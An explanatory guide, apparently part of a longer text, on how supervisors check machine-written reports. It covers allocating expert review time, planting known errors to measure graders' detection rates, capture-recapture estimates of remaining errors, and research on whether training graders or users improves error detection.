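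| Reliable sources conflict | Two sources give very different calorie needs for the same disease | Which patients does each figure describe? |
| A mistake would do serious harm | A table appears to confirm a child's dose of a drug | Is this dose right for a child of this age and weight? |
| Adjudicators disagree about the same evidence | One thinks a study shows that a drug causes headaches, and the other sees only a correlation | Can this kind of study show the cause? |

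The third reason applies even when everyone agrees, because non-experts may all misread a source in the same way. The other reasons apply only after someone has looked for evidence. After looking, Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers were unable to confirm or refute the section in only about 5% of cases.

At that rate, about 3 of the 53 flagged claims would need an expert because the evidence was missing. Disagreements could add many more, since two fact-checkers who judged the same section differed about a third of the time. Experts can disagree too, so a claim that could cause serious harm is worth showing to two of them separately.

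### How to spend two hours of an expert's time

Cecil and Freedman paid medical experts $130 an hour and fact-checkers $30. For a claim that either could settle, an expert would be cheaper only if they worked more than four times as fast as a fact-checker.

Suppose a supervisor can pay $260 for two hours of an expert's time. At five minutes per claim, the expert can judge 24 claims. In the example with three independent graders, 46% of the flagged claims are wrong, compared with 2.7% of the unflagged ones.

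The expert could instead spend the two hours writing rubric questions. Suppose the questions cover 10 of the 50 errors, and graders who use them catch 90% of those 10. The any-flag rule would already have caught 49% of those 10, so graders using the rubric catch about four more errors per report. If the supervisor has several reports on the same task with similar errors, graders can reuse the questions on all of them.

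| Use of the two hours | Errors confirmed or added, one report | Errors confirmed or added, five similar reports |
|---|---|---|
| Judging 24 flagged claims | 11 | 11 |
| Judging 24 random unflagged claims | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Writing rubric questions | 4 | 21 |

For a single report, the expert should judge flagged claims, starting with those the adjudicators could not settle. With these figures, writing the rubric becomes the better choice from the third similar report onwards. The calculation leaves out the time graders spend applying the rubric, and a rubric that covers fewer errors would need more reports to become the better choice. Ofqual similarly concluded that better question papers and mark schemes would improve exam marking more than double marking would, at a fraction of the cost.

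Checking random unflagged claims is a poor way to find individual errors, but it can show whether the graders are missing far more than expected, so it is worth using about five of the 24 judgments this way, especially with new graders or an unfamiliar subject. If only 2.7% of unflagged claims are wrong, the expert has less than a 1% chance of finding two or more errors among the five. If the expert does find two or more, the supervisor should have the unflagged claims checked again before anyone relies on the report.

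## Training graders and monitoring them with planted errors

An organisation can count the errors its graders flag, but not the ones they miss. It can hide known errors in the work and see how many the graders find. This is cheaper than paying an expert to check every report again, which would leave little need for the other graders.

### Seeds in examination marking

Exam boards in England monitor most of their on-screen marking with seeds, the pre-marked answers that Pointer used to compare science examiners. According to Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018), senior examiners choose some pupils' answers before marking starts and agree on a definitive mark for each. They also set a tolerance, which is usually zero for a one-mark question. An eight-mark question might allow one mark either way, so if the definitive mark is 6, a marker can give 5, 6 or 7.

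The seeds then appear among the ordinary answers, and markers don't know which ones they are. A marker whose marks fall outside the tolerance has to stop marking that question while a team leader reviews their work and gives feedback. At WJEC, a Welsh exam board, the marker must also mark more practice items before returning to live marking. A marker who has to stop repeatedly may be permanently barred from marking that question. The board may also check and correct the marks they have already given, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

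Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) report in *Marking consistency metrics* that seeds usually make up about 5% of an examiner's marking. In their 2015 physics data, markers gave the definitive mark to 95% of seeds and were within one mark of it on more than 99%.

Seeds take time to prepare and, as Ofqual notes, may not be worthwhile in subjects with few candidates. They may not be worthwhile either for an organisation that checks only a few reports a year.

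### Planting errors in machine-written work

A supervisor can adapt the method as follows:

1. Choose claims that someone has already confirmed against a source.
2. Turn each one into a false claim of a particular type, such as an altered number or a missing condition. Anyone with the source can alter a number, but an expert should write the invalid steps and misleading omissions.
3. Change anything nearby that would give the error away.
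4. Record the original, the altered version, the type of error and the evidence that it is false.
5. Tell the graders that some of the work contains planted errors, but not where.
6. Restore the original claims before anyone uses the report.

The last step is essential because a planted error that stays in a report is a real error, whereas a marker's verdict on a seed never affects the pupil's result.

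The supervisor also needs to count false alarms. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, planted errors in the AI's work on three tasks and none on two others, so the researchers could count both the faulty drafts people accepted and the sound ones they rejected.

Suppose a grader finds 12 of 30 planted errors, with these results for each type:

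| Type of error | Planted | Found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered number | 8 | 6 | 75% | 41% to 93% |
| Invented source | 8 | 4 | 50% | 22% to 78% |
| Missing condition | 7 | 1 | 14% | 3% to 51% |
| Invalid step | 7 | 1 | 14% | 3% to 51% |
| All | 30 | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% |

The last column shows how far chance could have shifted each rate. It uses the Wilson interval, which suits small samples:

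(p + k² ÷ 2n ± k √[p(1 − p) ÷ n + k² ÷ 4n²]) ÷ (1 + k² ÷ n)

where p is the share of errors found, n is the number planted, and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 out of 30, this gives (0.464 ± 0.187) ÷ 1.128, or 25% to 58%. The grader might therefore miss anywhere from two-fifths to three-quarters of such errors. With 48 out of 120, the interval would narrow to between 32% and 49%.

The detection rates for individual error types are too uncertain to rank. But the grader found 10 of the 16 errors that a search or a source would expose and only 2 of the 14 that take more judgement, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of errors. If two-thirds of the errors in real reports were missing conditions and invalid steps, this grader would find about 30% of them all, compared with 40% in this test.

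Even good graders miss many errors, so a supervisor can't stop a grader after a single miss. This differs from exam marking, where a board can stop a marker after one bad mark because competent markers rarely give one. If a typical grader finds 40% of planted errors, a supervisor who pauses everyone who finds four or fewer out of 20 will wrongly pause about one typical grader in 20. That is acceptable if a pause only means feedback and a second check of the grader's recent reports, but not if it means dismissal.

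Planted errors can also make graders more alert, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If a report has 1,000 claims and ten natural errors, altering 40 correct claims raises the share of errors from 1% to 5%. The supervisor should plant errors at a similar rate in all the work. Otherwise, graders may be more careful with the reports that contain planted errors, and the measured detection rate will be higher than the true rate for the rest.

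### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Exam boards largely avoid this problem because their seeds are answers written by real pupils. For machine-written reports, the closest equivalent is a passage from an earlier report in which an expert has confirmed an error. These passages are realistic, but they only include errors that someone noticed, so the errors that are hardest to spot may be missing.

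If there are too few real examples, a language model can write more. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested how well this works in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026). Their system paraphrased correct answers to general questions, then altered more of the facts at each of four levels of severity. Two evaluators blindly compared these versions with ones by a human expert and chose the version that better fitted the intended level.

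The researchers counted 82.5% of the 80 pairs as ties, including pairs on which one evaluator had a preference. Both evaluators called both versions good in only 32 pairs. The evaluators agreed little more than by chance (a kappa of 0.11). The result suggests that a model can alter facts about as well as an expert, but it does not show that either kind of alteration resembles the errors models make by accident.

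An example from Gharsallah and colleagues shows how a planted error can be too easy to catch. The altered answer moves the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, but still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and says that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A reader could catch the error without knowing any history. A model that had made this mistake on its own might well have written the rest of the paragraph to match. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some alterations create contradictions and that others leave the main meaning unchanged.

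Earlier researchers preferred edits by people. BUMP, a 2023 dataset, contains 889 pairs of news summaries in which a person added a single error to a correct summary. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, BUMP avoided model-written errors because they differed systematically from human ones. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a model to plant errors, but human edits may be no better a substitute when the graders' job is to find a model's mistakes.

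A supervisor can check whether planted errors are realistic by recording the natural errors that experts or users later find in the same reports. If graders caught 60% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, the planted errors are probably too easy. When every grader misses a planted error, the supervisor should check that it really is an error. Similarly, Rhead and colleagues note that if examiners most often give a seed a mark other than the definitive one, the definitive mark may be wrong.

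Graders may also learn to recognise the style of planted errors, which would raise their scores without helping them find natural errors. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers judged which of two texts a machine had written. Those who were told the right answer after each pair became more accurate, partly because they dropped mistaken ideas about machine style. Feedback on planted errors could likewise teach graders the habits of whoever wrote them.

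Several precautions make this less likely:

- Use errors from several people and models, along with some real ones.
- If a model rewords the passages with errors, have it reword some correct passages too, so that the rewording is not a clue.
- Don't reuse an error after giving feedback on it. Rhead and colleagues warn that examiners may remember the right mark when a seed reappears.
- Occasionally include errors by a new author. If the detection rate drops sharply, the graders had probably learned the old style.

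### Estimating how many errors remain

A detection rate gives a rough estimate of how many errors are still in the work. If the grader who found 40% of the planted errors also found ten natural ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there were about 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 natural errors, and 15 remain. Using the interval of 25% to 58% instead gives a total of 17 to 41 natural errors.

Capture-recapture can estimate how many errors a report contains without planting any. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For a report, two graders work separately and the supervisor counts the errors both find.

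Suppose one grader finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second grader found half of the first one's errors, so if that grader also found half of all the errors, there must be 20. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both

which gives 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the graders found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

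A small change in the overlap makes a large difference:

| Errors found by both | Different errors found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The formula assumes that each grader is equally likely to find every error. In practice, both graders tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

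For example, suppose a report has 40 errors. Each of two graders has a 50% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each grader finds 12 errors and they share 5.2, so the estimated total is 12 × 12 ÷ 5.2, or about 28. Together they find about 19, so the estimate would put the number remaining at about 9, when it is actually about 21.

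If neither grader can find the hard errors, the estimate leaves them out. The graders who found 12 and 10 errors could be working on a report with 20 errors they can recognise and another 20 that need subject knowledge. Their overlap would still give an estimate of 4 remaining errors, when the actual number is 24. Important claims therefore still need an expert's check, even when the estimate is low.

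Graders who discuss the report or see each other's flags will also flag too many of the same errors. If one grader checks sources and the other checks calculations, they will flag too few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high. Dividing the work this way may find more errors, but the supervisor still needs two people doing the same job to use capture-recapture.

An adjudicator should remove false alarms before anyone uses the formula. If the first grader also raised three false alarms and the second raised two, with no overlap, the estimate would rise by ten, to 15 × 12 ÷ 6 = 30.

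### Whether training helps

The evidence that training improves low detection rates is weak. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 22 randomised trials at medical journals. Five comparisons tested training, which did not improve the quality of reviewers' reports. Two tested reporting checklists, which did not improve the final manuscripts.

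Training may still be useful despite these results. Three of the five comparisons tested feedback from editors rather than a course, and one of those analysed only 22 of its 150 reviewers. The trials also rated reviews as a whole and did not pool the number of errors found. In the *BMJ* trial, one of the five, trained reviewers found slightly more planted errors, at least at first.

Adding a statistical reviewer had a clearer benefit. In two trials, it raised the rated quality of the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.98. The rating measures how clearly and fully a paper reports the research, not whether the research is sound. Even so, adding someone who already has the missing knowledge may help more than giving a short course to people who lack it.

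Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) tested a longer programme in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*. They asked 78 neurology residents (doctors in specialist training) to review five papers, each with ten planted errors. Half were supposed to discuss their first four reviews with a mentor.

Mentoring made no significant difference to review quality or to the residents' knowledge of statistics and research methods. Knowledge scores fell in both groups, though the second test used different questions and may have been harder. The mentored residents still felt they had learned more about research methods, rating this 3.69 out of 5 compared with 2.61 for the others. Only 44 residents reviewed the last paper and many mentoring meetings never happened, so the pilot could easily have missed a modest benefit. The reported results do not include how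 many of the planted errors the residents found.

Brief instruction about AI can make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read either a short text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly, or only the text's general introduction. The students then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles. Half the answers contained mistakes that ChatGPT had actually made.

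| Students | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction only | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Full text | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The drop in wrong answers accepted could be due to chance, but the rise in correct answers rejected was statistically significant. These averages give a d′ of 0.73 for students who read only the introduction and 0.37 for those who read the full text, so the full text seems to have made students flag more answers without helping them tell wrong answers from correct ones. The difference in d′ is very uncertain because the study had only 36 students. Students who read the full text still felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT.

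A longer, more practical course had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Some had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their questions. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems. Some of the suggested questions left out important information.

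After using one of these incomplete questions, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop pupils' judgments of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the question had been complete. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The study did not cover checking facts against outside sources, so it is only indirect evidence about finding subtle errors.

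Practice with an AI assistant may not prepare people to work without one. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items over four weeks. They did much better with the assistant's help, but their accuracy without it declined. The researchers suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue may explain part of the decline.

Satisfaction surveys would have made the mentoring programme and the text about ChatGPT look successful. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence for training educators to use AI also comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. An organisation should instead test its training by measuring performance on the task itself.

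To test whether training helps, a supervisor can train a randomly chosen half of the graders, then have everyone check the same reports a few weeks later. The reports should contain planted errors that neither group has seen, and the supervisor should compare both detection and false alarm rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, the supervisor needs about 95 verdicts on planted errors from each group. Ten graders per group could provide these by checking ten planted errors each, although the test would need more verdicts if some graders are much better than others.
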